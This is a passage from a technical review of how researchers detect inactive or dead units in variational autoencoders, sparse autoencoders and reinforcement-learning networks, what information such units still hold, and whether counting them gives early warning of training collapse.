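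The most informative comparison would be between two SAEs with the same k but very different death rates. If the one with more dead units predicted the factors less accurately while MIG and the image error stayed the same, both scores would have failed to reflect a real loss. If it predicted the factors equally well, the dead units would not have been needed for that. And if the second recipe kept nearly all the units alive at k = 50, the collapse would not be a fundamental limit.

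Freezing the VAE would also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the groups were trained separately and MIG varied as much between runs as Roy and colleagues found for top-k on Shapes3D, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 change in MIG would require about 55 runs per group. At their 35 minutes per run, each group would take 32 hours on one graphics card, so the experiment is practical even without freezing the VAE.

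## How is an inactive unit detected, and is it empty?

An inactive unit in a VAE has nearly the same code for every input. The posterior is the encoder's distribution for one input, and posterior collapse means that this distribution stays close to the prior whatever the input is. Total collapse affects every unit, as in the PixelCNN++ model that reconstructed an 8 as a 3. In partial collapse, known as the polarised regime, some units collapse and the rest stay informative.

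Researchers have several tests for inactive units, and the main ones nearly always agree in trained VAEs with a clear split between active and inactive units. But a unit that is inactive by all of these tests can still contain information about the input.

### Why units collapse

Units usually collapse because the model has more of them than it needs, or because the KL penalty is strong.

Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, trained β-VAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Models with ten units used all ten, but a model with 128 units used only about 11. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, found that a VAE with 50 units used 19 of them on MNIST, and that adding units didn't increase the number in use.

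The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, which Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, solved exactly. At the optimum, each unit in use encodes one principal component of the data. Let λ be the variance of the data along that component and s² the noise variance that the decoder assumes. With β added, their solution is

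Var(μ) = 1 − βs²/λ and σ² = βs²/λ

as long as λ is greater than βs². Otherwise the unit collapses, with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. For example, if s² = 1 and λ = 4, the variance of the unit's mean is 0.75 at β = 1, but at β = 4 the unit collapses.

Deep VAEs behaved similarly. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 units on MNIST and kept s² fixed. About 90% of the units collapsed at s² = 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. But preventing collapse with a small s² worsened the training objective, which was best at s² = 1 and far worse at 0.01. Lucas and colleagues also argue that researchers attribute too much of the collapse to the KL penalty. In the linear case, collapsed solutions can be local optima of the exact likelihood of the data when s² is too large.

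Burda and colleagues tested whether poor optimisation, rather than the objective, makes units inactive. They took a trained VAE with 19 active units and continued training it on their own objective, which uses 50 samples per image to get closer to the true likelihood. The number of active units rose to 22. When they switched a model with 25 active units from their objective to the ordinary VAE objective, the number fell to 23. The changes are small and come from one model each, but they suggest that the objective causes much of the inactivity.

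### The active-units rule

Burda and colleagues call a unit active if the variance of its mean across the data is above 0.01:

Var(μ) > 0.01

They give two justifications. In every model they examined, the variances formed two widely separated groups, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. Removing the inactive units also changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06 nats, out of totals of roughly 83 to 108 nats.

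The linear solution helps explain the separation. The variance of an active unit's mean falls below 0.01 only if λ exceeds βs² by about 1% or less, and few components are likely to be that close to the limit.

Other papers apply the rule differently. Clapham and colleagues cite one that uses a threshold of 0.02. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) keeps 0.01 but estimates each mean by averaging 1,000 samples of the noisy code. For a fully collapsed unit, the noise left in those averages has a variance of 0.001, well below the threshold. With 100 samples the variance would be 0.01, and an empty unit could count as active.

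### Definitions based on the KL and on noise

Lucas and colleagues complain that researchers have not measured posterior collapse consistently. Their own definition uses each unit's KL divergence from the prior. A unit has (ε, δ)-collapsed if

P[KL < ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over inputs. They set δ to 0.01 and, for their main results, ε to 0.01 nats, so a unit has collapsed if its KL is below 0.01 on at least 99% of inputs.

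The tolerance ε matters because trained units rarely match the prior exactly, which is why *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) criticises an earlier definition that requires an exact match. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) argues that a single tolerance is also unsuitable because it misses collapse in some regions of the data and exaggerates it in others, so the paper lets the tolerance vary with the input.

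Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, look at the noise instead. They divide units into three types:

- An **active** unit has little noise on every input, so its sampled value stays close to its mean.
- A **passive** unit has a mean near 0 and a noise variance near 1 on every input.
- A **mixed** unit is active on some inputs and passive on others.

In practice, the classification depends on the average and variance of σ² across the data. If the variance is below 0.1, a unit is passive when the average is within 0.1 of 1 and active when it is within 0.1 of 0. Every other unit counts as mixed, including some that never switch between active and passive. In the linear VAE, for example, a unit with λ = 2βs² has a noise variance of 0.5 on every input, so it would count as mixed.

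These definitions can give different results for a unit that responds to something rare. Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and very little noise on one image in 200, and matches the prior exactly on the rest. The variance of its mean is 0.0199, so it is active at a threshold of 0.01 and just inactive at 0.02. It is collapsed under the KL rule, because its KL is zero on 99.5% of images, and passive under the rule from Bonheme and Grzes. The unit may still be the most useful one in the model, for example if the images it responds to are the ones that contain a tumour.

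### Dead units in sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers count how often a unit fires, meaning how often its value is above zero. Their thresholds differ much more than those for VAEs:

| Source | A unit is dead if it fires |
| --- | --- |
| Roy and colleagues | on fewer than 0.1% of evaluation images |
| Korznikov and colleagues | on less than one input in a million |
| Gao and colleagues | on none of the last 10 million tokens |
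| *SynthSAEBench* | never, across the evaluation set |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | never, across the training data |

A unit that fires on one input in 10,000 counts as dead under the 0.1% threshold but alive under the one-in-a-million threshold, which is a thousand times lower.

Whether a unit counts as inactive under a "never fires" rule also depends on how many tokens the researcher checks. Suppose a unit fires on average once in 10 million tokens, independently each time. Its chance of never firing is 90% over 1 million tokens, 37% over 10 million, and below 0.01% over 100 million, the window that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses to measure the firing rates of some of its SAEs. Short windows are even less reliable on real text, because mentions of a rare topic tend to cluster in a few documents.

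The choice can also affect training. Gao and colleagues use the same count, typically taken across 10 million tokens, to decide which units to try to revive with an auxiliary loss. They cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million units were alive, so an SAE can have far more units than it uses.

### How the VAE tests are related

Clapham and colleagues connect the KL, the variance and a third measure, the entropy h(μ) of the unit's mean. They show that

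½ ln 2π + ½E[μ²] ≥ ½ ln(2πe Var(μ)) ≥ h(μ)

Each quantity is the average penalty for predicting the unit's mean with a probability distribution, where the penalty is the negative log of the density at the true value. The left quantity uses the standard normal prior, the middle one uses the best normal distribution, and the right one uses the best distribution of any kind. A wider choice of distributions can't raise the lowest achievable penalty, so the penalty never increases from left to right. The term ½E[μ²] on the left is the part of the KL that depends on the mean.

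The average KL also bounds the variance of a unit's mean μ more directly. The noise terms in the KL are never negative, so the average KL is at least ½E[μ²], which is at least ½Var(μ). An average KL below 0.005 nats therefore guarantees that Var(μ) is below 0.01. A low variance doesn't guarantee a low KL, however. For example, if a unit's mean is always 0 and its σ is always 0.5, Var(μ) is zero but the KL is 0.32 nats.

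The right-hand inequality shows that a small variance forces a low entropy, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. If the mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, its entropy is at most about −3.2 nats. This limit goes to negative infinity as the variance approaches zero.

But low entropy doesn't imply a small variance. Clapham and colleagues give the counterexample of a unit whose mean is always very close to either a or −a. Suppose a is 1 and the distribution of means has a narrow spike at each value, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The variance is about 1, but the entropy is −4.8 nats, the same as for a single spike with a standard deviation of 0.002. An entropy threshold could therefore reject a unit that researchers hope to find, such as one that perfectly separates hearts from squares.

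Entropy is the better measure when distributions differ but have the same variance. Clapham and colleagues mixed a narrow normal distribution with a wide one. As they increased the share of the wide part, they adjusted the width to keep the total variance constant, and the entropy rose steadily. They recommend variance as the default, since it takes little compute, and entropy as a fallback when something holds the variance fixed.

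### Why the 0.01 threshold works

To compare the tests on trained models, Clapham and colleagues trained 180 of them, with four designs, three datasets, five settings and three random seeds. The designs were:

- the β-VAE
- the identifiable VAE, which receives extra information such as the class label and has a prior that depends on it
- an autoencoder without noise that penalises the volume its codes occupy
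- an autoencoder that penalises large code values, which served as a control because it should have no inactive units.

For each model, they set an entropy threshold in the first large gap above the least variable units. If a model had no such gap, they did not divide its units. They found such a gap in 96 models: 39 of the 45 identifiable VAEs, 22 of the β-VAEs, 35 of the volume-penalised autoencoders and none of the controls.

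The entropy threshold and the 0.01 variance rule disagreed on only 52 of the roughly 5,900 units in those 96 models, or 0.9%. They disagreed so rarely because the gap was 1,000 to 10,000 times the standard deviation of the error in the entropy estimates. Almost any threshold inside a gap that wide, not just 0.01, gives the same result.

This is strong evidence for the 0.01 rule in models with a clear split, but it doesn't cover the other 84 models. Of those, 45 were controls, and in the remaining 39 the units either formed a continuum or had no informative group above the gap. The 0.01 rule still gives a count of active units for such models, but in a continuum that count can depend heavily on the threshold.

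The rule also works only if something fixes the scale of the units. In an autoencoder with no penalty, someone could divide a unit by 1,000 and multiply the matching decoder weights by 1,000. The reconstructions would stay the same, but the unit's variance would fall by a factor of a million, so the rule would count it as inactive. A VAE's prior prevents this. Most of the 52 disagreements came from the volume-penalised autoencoders, where nothing keeps the units' variance near 1.

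### What inactive units still contain

All these tests measure how much a unit varies, or how far it departs from the prior. They don't measure what the variation is about. Clapham and colleagues examined this by training logistic regressions to predict the class label from the mean representation. They first used only the active units, then added the inactive ones. In a control, they added columns of random noise in place of the inactive units. They rescaled every column to the same variance, so that small values counted as much as large ones. The accuracies were:

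| Model and dataset | Active units | With inactive units | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiable VAE, MNIST | 97.4% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| Identifiable VAE, smallNORB | 63.8% | 96.7% | 61.2% |
| Identifiable VAE, dSprites | 43.1% | 80.1% | 42.0% |
| β-VAE, smallNORB | 54.1% | 60.5% | 53.4% |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 44.1% | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Volume-penalised, MNIST | 78.4% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
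| Volume-penalised, smallNORB | 68.4% | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| Volume-penalised, dSprites | 43.1% | 47.5% | 42.7% |

The inactive units raised accuracy in every case. The gain was largest for identifiable VAEs on smallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs in five categories, and on dSprites. The noise columns gave almost no gain or a small loss, so the improvement didn't come from giving the classifier more inputs.

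The inactive units already contain this information before rescaling. A linear classifier can make up for a unit's small values by giving it a large weight, but training usually penalizes large weights. In the identifiable VAEs on smallNORB, rescaling the inactive units raised accuracy by 20.7 points under the normal penalty. When Clapham and colleagues weakened the penalty, the gain shrank to 0.4 points, because the classifier could then use the small values without rescaling.

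Bonheme and Grzes had already seen a sign of this in β-VAEs trained on dSprites, where the passive units' means became more informative about the factors as the penalty increased. The same units' sampled values predicted the factors no better than guessing, so the units had been correctly classified as passive.

### Leaked labels and spare capacity

An identifiable VAE's encoder receives the label as an input, so its inactive units might only be copying the label. Clapham and colleagues therefore predicted factors that are independent of the label. In dSprites, where the label was shape, the inactive units raised accuracy on scale from 41.0% to 51.2% and on position from 17.1% to 23.0%. In smallNORB, they raised accuracy on the horizontal viewing angle from 14.7% to 18.5% and on elevation from 16.1% to 19.4%. Noise columns gave no improvement. A copy of the label couldn't produce these gains,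 so some of the inactive units' content must come from the images.

A VAE does not have to be identifiable to keep much content in its inactive units. Having spare units is enough, although the evidence comes from a single model. The β-VAEs in the main experiment had only ten units each, so few were inactive. When Clapham and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 128 units on dSprites without labels, 118 units became inactive. These inactive units raised accuracy by 7 points on scale, 8 on orientation and 18–22 on position.

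The identifiable VAEs spread the label across more of their inactive units. When Clapham and colleagues tested inactive units one at a time on dSprites, without rescaling, 94% of the identifiable VAE's units predicted shape better than chance, compared with 34% of the large β-VAE's. Random fluctuations would put about half of the units above chance, so the β-VAE's units showed no sign of holding the label individually. Together, though, the β-VAE's inactive units predicted shape with 53.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing.

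These results don't show that the VAE learned to represent this content in its inactive units. A VAE usually computes its means as weighted sums of the encoder's last hidden layer, which contains much information about the image. If a unit's weights are tiny but not zero, its mean is a faint mixture of that information. Random weighted sums of the same layer would be a useful null baseline. If they predicted the factors as well as the inactive units do, the content of those units would be a residue of the encoder and not something the VAE had learned to represent.

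### Why the decoder can't use what a classifier can read

Burda and colleagues found that removing inactive units made almost no difference to the model, but Clapham and colleagues found that the same kind of unit can greatly improve a classifier. Both can be true because the decoder receives the noisy sampled value, whereas the classifier receives the mean.

In an inactive unit, the means of different classes are only about 0.01 apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. The noise hides almost all the difference, as in the earlier example of hearts and squares. Someone guessing between two equally common classes from the noisy value would be right only 50.2% of the time.

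Clapham and colleagues also give a general limit. If a unit's noise has the same σ for every input, the information in its sampled value is at most

I(x; z) ≤ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

With σ = 1, a unit at the threshold of the active-units rule can pass the decoder at most 0.005 nats. The inactive units in their trained models were typically far below the threshold, with means whose standard deviation was about 0.006. At that level, even 118 units together could pass at most about 0.002 nats.

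The experimental results are consistent with this limit. On smallNORB, predicting the label from the identifiable VAE's inactive units alone was 87.5% accurate with their rescaled means and 20.1% accurate with their sampled values. Always choosing the most common class gives 21.2%. Accuracy from the active units alone fell much less, from 62.3% to 56.1%.

The decoder also gains nothing from using such a faint signal, so the unit stays inactive. Bonheme and Grzes explain that when the decoder doesn't use a unit, only the KL penalty affects it. The penalty pushes the unit's mean towards 0 and its noise variance towards 1.

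### Which kind of inactivity matters

The right test depends on what someone plans to do with the representation:

- **To generate or reconstruct images**, only the decoder's use of a unit matters. Inactive units can go, and the active-units rule is a good way to find them if the model has a clear split.
- **To learn what a unit does by changing it and watching the output**, the same test applies, because moving an inactive unit within its normal range changes almost nothing.
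- **To train a classifier on the means**, it is worth testing the inactive units before deleting them. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing them if the classifier is sensitive to correlated inputs, because inactive units' means correlate with one another and with those of active units.
- **To keep a sensitive property out of published codes**, removing it from the active units isn't enough. The published means could still reveal it through the inactive ones.

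The difference also affects the mutual information gap (MIG). MIG is usually computed from the means, although Clapham and colleagues suggest that disentanglement research overlooked the content of inactive units because it evaluates sampled codes. MIG's bins also in effect rescale every unit, so an inactive unit with a faint copy of a factor can have as much measured information about it as the active unit that the decoder relies on. The gap for that factor would then be 0, even though only the active unit affects the images. Excluding inactive units before computing MIG would avoid this.

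### Whether the finding applies to exact zeros

An SAE unit that never fires outputs exactly zero on every input. Because these outputs are identical, rescaling them reveals no differences, and no classifier can use them to tell inputs apart. The finding from VAEs therefore doesn't apply to such units.

A dead unit could still carry information in its pre-activation, the number that the SAE computes just before it sets weak units to zero. Suppose a dead unit's pre-activation is −8 on French text and −12 on English text. A classifier could use this number to tell the languages apart, although the unit outputs zero for both. Gao and colleagues fit classifiers to pre-activations when they test whether an SAE has a unit for a known feature, so a dead unit could in principle get the best score. But a pre-activation only measures how far the language model's activation points in one direction,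 and even a random direction can carry some information about the language. A good score would therefore show that the language model represents the feature, but it would be only weak evidence that the SAE has learned the feature.

Units that are silent on only some inputs are a different case. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined SAE units that had been active and then stopped firing. About 80% had pre-activations close to zero or to their firing threshold, and only a few were strongly negative. Many of these units had narrowly missed firing, but the output doesn't show this because a silent unit outputs zero however close it came.

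Many "dead" SAE units fire occasionally, and their content can matter more than that of an inactive VAE unit. Suppose a unit fires on one image in 2,000, always for the same rare object. It counts as dead under the 0.1% rule and provides only 0.006 bits per image on average. But when it fires, it provides 11 bits, because it narrows the possibilities to one image in 2,000, and the decoder receives that signal without added noise. Deleting the unit would remove the object from the reconstruction.

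## Do inactive units give early warning of collapse?

A count of inactive units gives early warning of collapse only if it rises before other harm appears, does so in most runs that go wrong, and rarely rises in runs that go well. The evidence so far doesn't show that any count meets all three conditions. In some VAEs, units are inactive from the first step. In one well-documented SAE collapse, the error began to climb within eight training steps of the trigger. In networks that have to keep learning, the link between dead units and later problems varies from task to task.

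Roy and colleagues suggested that dead SAE units could give early warning of trouble. But neither MIG nor the image error clearly got worse in their experiment, so they could not measure the lead time between the warning and the harm.

False alarms matter because most runs don't collapse. Suppose 10 of 100 runs will collapse, and an alarm goes off in 9 of them and in 18 of the other 90. The alarm catches nearly every collapse, but two-thirds of the alarms are false.

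### VAE units that never switch on

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, studied how posterior collapse develops during training. The decoder and the prior together imply a distribution of codes for each input, called the model posterior. With β = 1, training maximises the average of

ln p(x) − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ model posterior)

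The first term rewards the decoder for using the code where that helps model the data. The second penalises any mismatch between the encoder and the decoder's use of the code. If the decoder starts to use the code before the encoder has learned to store information in it, the mismatch grows, and the easiest way to remove it is for the decoder to ignore the code again.

He and colleagues observed this sequence in a VAE with one unit, trained on artificial word sequences. For the 500 inputs they followed, both distributions started close to the prior. The model posteriors then spread apart while the encoder's means stayed near zero, and later the model posteriors returned to the prior. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) summarises the finding as the encoder always collapsing far before the decoder. Even so, the count of inactive units could not rise to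 give early warning, because the active-units rule depends only on the encoder, where the unit was inactive from the start. The only sign of trouble is that units stay inactive, which is also true of healthy runs at the very start of training.

Early intervention did help. He and colleagues updated the encoder many times before each decoder update, until the mutual information between code and input stopped rising, usually within five epochs. Ordinary training then took over. The results for VAEs with 32 units on two collections of text, averaged over five runs, were:

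| Model | Active units, Yahoo | Negative log-likelihood, Yahoo | Active units, Yelp | Negative log-likelihood, Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary VAE | 0 | 329.0 | 0 | 358.3 |
| Extra encoder updates | 8.0 | 328.2 | 7.4 | 356.9 |
| Language model with no code | – | 328.0 | – | 358.1 |

On Yahoo, the repaired VAE modelled the text no better than a model without a code (lower likelihood figures are better), although its units now carried information. Training took two to four times as long. He and colleagues applied the extra updates from the first step of every run, so their experiment shows that these updates can prevent collapse. It doesn't test whether researchers can use a count of inactive units to decide when to step in.

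They also show that the KL penalty gives poor early warning of collapse. When they started with a low weight on the penalty and raised it gradually, the KL rose early in training while the mutual information stayed small, and the model then collapsed. The KL rose because the pooled codes drifted away from the prior, not because the code became informative.

### Remedies for dead SAE units

Researchers have several ways of reviving dead units in SAEs. Resampling gives them new starting weights. The auxiliary loss in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works in three steps:

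1. Find the units that have been silent for a set number of training steps.
2. For each input, choose the dead units with the largest pre-activations.
3. Train them to rebuild the residual x − x̂, which the loss treats as a fixed target.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) lists 512 dead units at a time and a weight of 1/32 as typical settings for the auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of loss eliminated almost all dead units by the end of training. For the ReLU SAEs they trained on GPT-4, they replaced resampling with an L1 penalty that rose gradually over the first 5% of training, and these SAEs also generally had few dead units.

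The polysemous-words paper also plots the number of dead units during training. Adding Ghost Grad, another extra loss that sends a gradient to silent units, largely prevented the number from rising. The plot doesn't show whether other problems would have followed without Ghost Grad, so we can't use it to measure how far in advance dead units would warn of them.

All these remedies make the count of inactive units harder to use as a warning. If an auxiliary loss keeps reviving units, the count can stay low while the problem that makes them inactive gets worse. Logging how many units the remedy revives at each check would be more informative than the final count.

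### An SAE that collapsed within eight steps

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) describe a collapse in unusual detail in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE's units can be negative or positive, so one unit can cover two opposite directions. A unit outputs zero when its gate value lies between two learned thresholds. They trained the SAE at three sites in each of two language models, and it was stable at five of the six. At the sixth, the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, the version with 32,768 units had an average explained variance of −0.006 at an L0 of 64. The other designs they tried there reached at least 0.99.

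To find the cause, Wieciech and colleagues examined the saved histories of every run at that site and added 12 new runs. Most runs kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps. In the reported runs, the error typically began its lasting rise eight steps after the thresholds began to learn. In the new runs with the same schedule, the rise began within four steps. Changing the length of the fixed period or the weight of the auxiliary loss didn't help, and all 12 new runs collapsed. Halving the number of units didn't prevent collapse either. No run collapsed when the thresholds of dead units were reset each time the units were resampled, although 4 of the 16 full-width runs with resets got noticeably worse.

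Wieciech and colleagues infer that the instability arises through the dead units, and the success of the resets makes this plausible. They don't report how the number of dead units changed over time. In the fastest runs, a standard count could not have reacted to the trigger in time, because at their batch size of 128 activations, a rule that counts a unit as dead after 10 million tokens without activity needs 78,125 steps. Any warning in those runs would have had to come from units that died before the thresholds began to learn. In some half-width runs, the error did not rise until 40,000 to 130,000 steps after the trigger, so counting dead units could be worth testing there.

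The final counts would have pointed to the wrong model. At the site of the collapse, about 40% of the collapsing SAE's units were dead, compared with about 57% in an ordinary gated SAE of the same width, which was stable in all 24 runs. (A gated SAE decides whether a unit fires separately from how strongly it fires.) Results from another site, the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-1B, also show how loosely the two measures are related:

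| SAE | Dead units | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-aware | 0.8% | 0.741 |
| Ordinary gated | 73.7% | 0.711 |
| AbsTopK, which keeps the k largest values of either sign | 0.0% | 0.666 |
| Sign-aware without its auxiliary loss | 97.8% | 0.353 |

The first three rows have an L0 of 64. The gated SAE explained more of the variance than AbsTopK, even though almost three quarters of its units were dead. The last row is a real failure, with only about two units firing per input, so an extreme number of dead units can accompany a serious problem.

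### Networks that must keep learning

Networks that train on a series of tasks often become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, are prone to the same problem because their training targets change as they learn.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a neuron dormant if its average absolute activation is at most a small fraction τ of the average for its layer. In DQN agents, which learn Atari games by estimating how much reward each action will bring, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Changes in the training targets seem to be the main cause, because in an image classifier the share fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the researchers shuffled them.

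Dormant neurons tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training didn't hurt the agent's performance. Any harm must therefore come later, when the agent has something new to learn. When Sokar and colleagues trained an agent with many dormant neurons to imitate a better one, its performance got worse, while a newly initialised network kept improving. They also developed ReDo, which gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. ReDo reduced dormancy and improved the agents' scores, especially when they made many updates per step of play.

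ReDo's success suggests that dormancy, or something else ReDo changes, was limiting these agents' performance. But Sokar and colleagues didn't measure how long the share of dormant neurons had been rising before performance dropped. The comparison with a new network is even weaker evidence, because the old network differed from it in much more than its dormant neurons.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measured plasticity directly. Every 5,000 training steps, they copied an agent's network and tested how well the copy could learn ten random functions in 2,000 steps each. Across 128 DQN agents, they compared plasticity with four simple statistics, including the sparsity of the network's activity. Each statistic correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others, and all the correlations were weak.

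Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of these statistics can be the cause of plasticity loss. A statistic can still be a useful warning without being a cause, but only if its relationship to plasticity loss always has the same direction, so the reversals count against these statistics as warnings too. Plasticity also often fell without saturated units, and any warning based on dead units would miss those collapses.

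They did find one case in which units died in large numbers. They trained a network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then changed the labels. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides its average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. After the change the gradients grew suddenly but the estimate lagged behind, so the updates became huge and killed most of the ReLU units. Making the estimate adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the divisor prevented the failure. The deaths were part of the failure and didn't come early enough to be a useful warning.

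Later work also finds that dead units are only part of the explanation for loss of plasticity. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) finds that no earlier explanation, including a fall in the number of active neurons, is sufficient in all the settings it considers. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies several mechanisms, including growing weights and large training targets. It reports that resetting dead units helps but can't fix problems that larger networks have from initialisation.

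The best evidence for the dead-unit count comes from *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025). Settings with less than about 8% dead units consistently reached an average accuracy of 27–33%, while those with more than 25% reached 20% or lower. The overall correlation between dead units and accuracy was −0.51, so dead units accounted for about a quarter of the variance. But a correlation between runs doesn't show whether units died before accuracy fell within a run.

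### False alarms

Units often switch off because fewer are enough to represent the data. For example, a VAE with 128 units used only about 11 on handwritten digits. Widening an SAE can also increase the share of inactive units without causing collapse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-9B with k = 64. When they increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 units, the share of units that never fired in their sample rose from 24% to 49%. But the number of live units also rose, from about 12,500 to 33,800, and the reconstruction error fell.

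Short counting windows make rare features look dead and can also disrupt training. The subspace-aware SAEs use a window of 100 training steps on GPT-2 and 1,000 on Mistral. If a batch held 4,096 tokens, a unit that works properly but fires on average only once in a million tokens would have a 66% chance of not firing during the shorter window, and the auxiliary loss would repeatedly retrain it.

But rare firing can indicate a problem. *SynthSAEBench* interprets its "dead" units that still fired occasionally as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. The firing rate alone can't distinguish such a unit from one that detects something rare, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate it.

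A relative score such as Sokar and colleagues' can also give a false alarm when the rest of the layer becomes more active. If a neuron's average activation stays at 1 while the layer's average rises from 10 to 100, its score falls from 0.1 to 0.01. At a threshold of 0.025, the neuron now counts as dormant, even though its own average activation hasn't changed.

### Collapses that a count misses

A model can have few dead units and still learn poor features. The SAEs with frozen random parts had dead rates of 1% or less. In the VAE experiments, one setting on Yelp had 3.8 active units on average but only 0.1 nats of mutual information between code and input. On a set of handwritten characters, He and colleagues made all 32 units active by reducing β to 0.2, but the negative log-likelihood was 106.0, worse than the 89.1 of a model with 5.6 active units.

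Units can also fail by firing too much. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) points out that a ReLU unit that is positive on every input just passes on a weighted sum, so it no longer helps the network to separate different kinds of input. On a long series of image-classification tasks, ReDo removed most of the units that never fired, but many others then fired on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. A count of dormant units would have shown only the improvement. On a second benchmark, ReDo ended with more dormant neurons than ordinary training did (62.3% compared with 50.0%).

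Robine and colleagues also controlled the firing rates directly, by shifting each unit's threshold until it fired on about half of its inputs. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by about one percentage point over an already stable network, with gains in all ten task sequences. This is good evidence that firing rates matter for learning. But in the untreated network the rates fell at about the same time as accuracy, which gives little support for using them as an early warning.

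A unit may also fire normally while learning nothing. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) therefore replaces each unit's activation in the dormancy score with the size of the gradient it receives. Agents performed worse as the share of units with low gradients increased.

### Indicators that don't count inactive units

Huang and colleagues examined a failure that counting dead units doesn't detect. They measured a unit's sensitivity, the probability that a unit active on one text is also active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, and looked at rare units, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Their average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128, while width made little difference. In the widest SAEs, the squared error fell from 1.35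 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128, and about 97% of the units were still alive at k = 128.

The indicator is the active margin, the distance between an active unit's score and the cutoff for being among the k largest. Of the active units closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. When a unit that dropped out was compared with one that stayed active, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73–85% of the time, depending on the layer. Some of these dropouts may be correct, since a paraphrase can remove the word that a unit detects.

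The margin predicts what a unit will do on another text, but not what will happen later in training. Huang and colleagues tracked the share of inputs with almost equal scores just above and below the cutoff. This share rose from 10% to 54% as k increased. When they trained active units to stay above their competitors on paraphrases, sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555 but the share stayed at 54%, so it can't show whether a repair has worked.

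*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) measures how early warning signs appear before collapse in language models that train repeatedly on text written by their own earlier versions. Its two indicators are the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts and how much the model's internal representations change from one generation to the next. Neither indicator is a count of inactive units. The alarm goes off mainly when entropy falls below half its starting value. Zhang defines collapse as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rising above five times its lowest value and staying there. The alarm preceded collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

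All five of those runs collapsed, so they couldn't reveal false alarms, but an additional experiment with GPT-2 did. When 10% of the training text was real, entropy fell from 3.48 to 1.69 by the second generation, just under half its initial value. But perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended at 29.7, slightly better than at the start.

The lead time also depends on how much perplexity must rise to count as collapse. In the GPT-2 run without added real text, entropy crossed the threshold at generation 4 and perplexity passed five times its minimum at generation 7, which gives a lead time of three generations. But perplexity had already more than doubled by generation 4, from 23.0 to 50.1, so the lead time would be zero if doubling counted as collapse.

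Acting on the warning wasn't clearly useful either. Zhang used entropy to decide how much of the training text should be synthetic, which prevented collapse and gave a final perplexity of 11.9. Fixing the synthetic share at the same average, 27%, gave a better perplexity of 10.9. That average was known only in hindsight, but the benefit evidently came from using less synthetic text, not from adjusting the share in response to entropy.

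### Tracking inactivity in practice

The following measurements make a count of inactive units much easier to interpret:

- Record every unit's firing rate from the first step, at regular intervals. Robine and colleagues use a running average that gives the latest batch a weight of 1%, so half of its content comes from the last 69 batches. This suits ordinary ReLU networks, but for SAE units that fire once in a million tokens it is better to count firings over many millions of tokens.
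- Plot a histogram of the rates for each layer. In Robine and colleagues' untreated network, the first two layers stayed active while the later ones went silent, which an average over the whole network would blur. SAE units are meant to fire rarely, so their histogram needs a logarithmic scale, and a rate of 50% is not a sensible target for them.
- Count dead units at several thresholds, such as no firings at all, one in a million and one in 10,000. If the count changes greatly between thresholds, many of the units are rare and not dead.
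- Train a narrower and a wider model on the same data, and compare the number of live units as well as the dead share. If the wider model has no more live units than the narrower one, the data may not need them. To check, revive some of the dead units and see whether the error falls.

To use any of these as an alarm, a researcher should first define collapse, then choose the threshold on one set of runs and test it on another set that includes healthy runs. They should report the lead time, the missed collapses and the false alarms.

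## Which other measurements hold up better?

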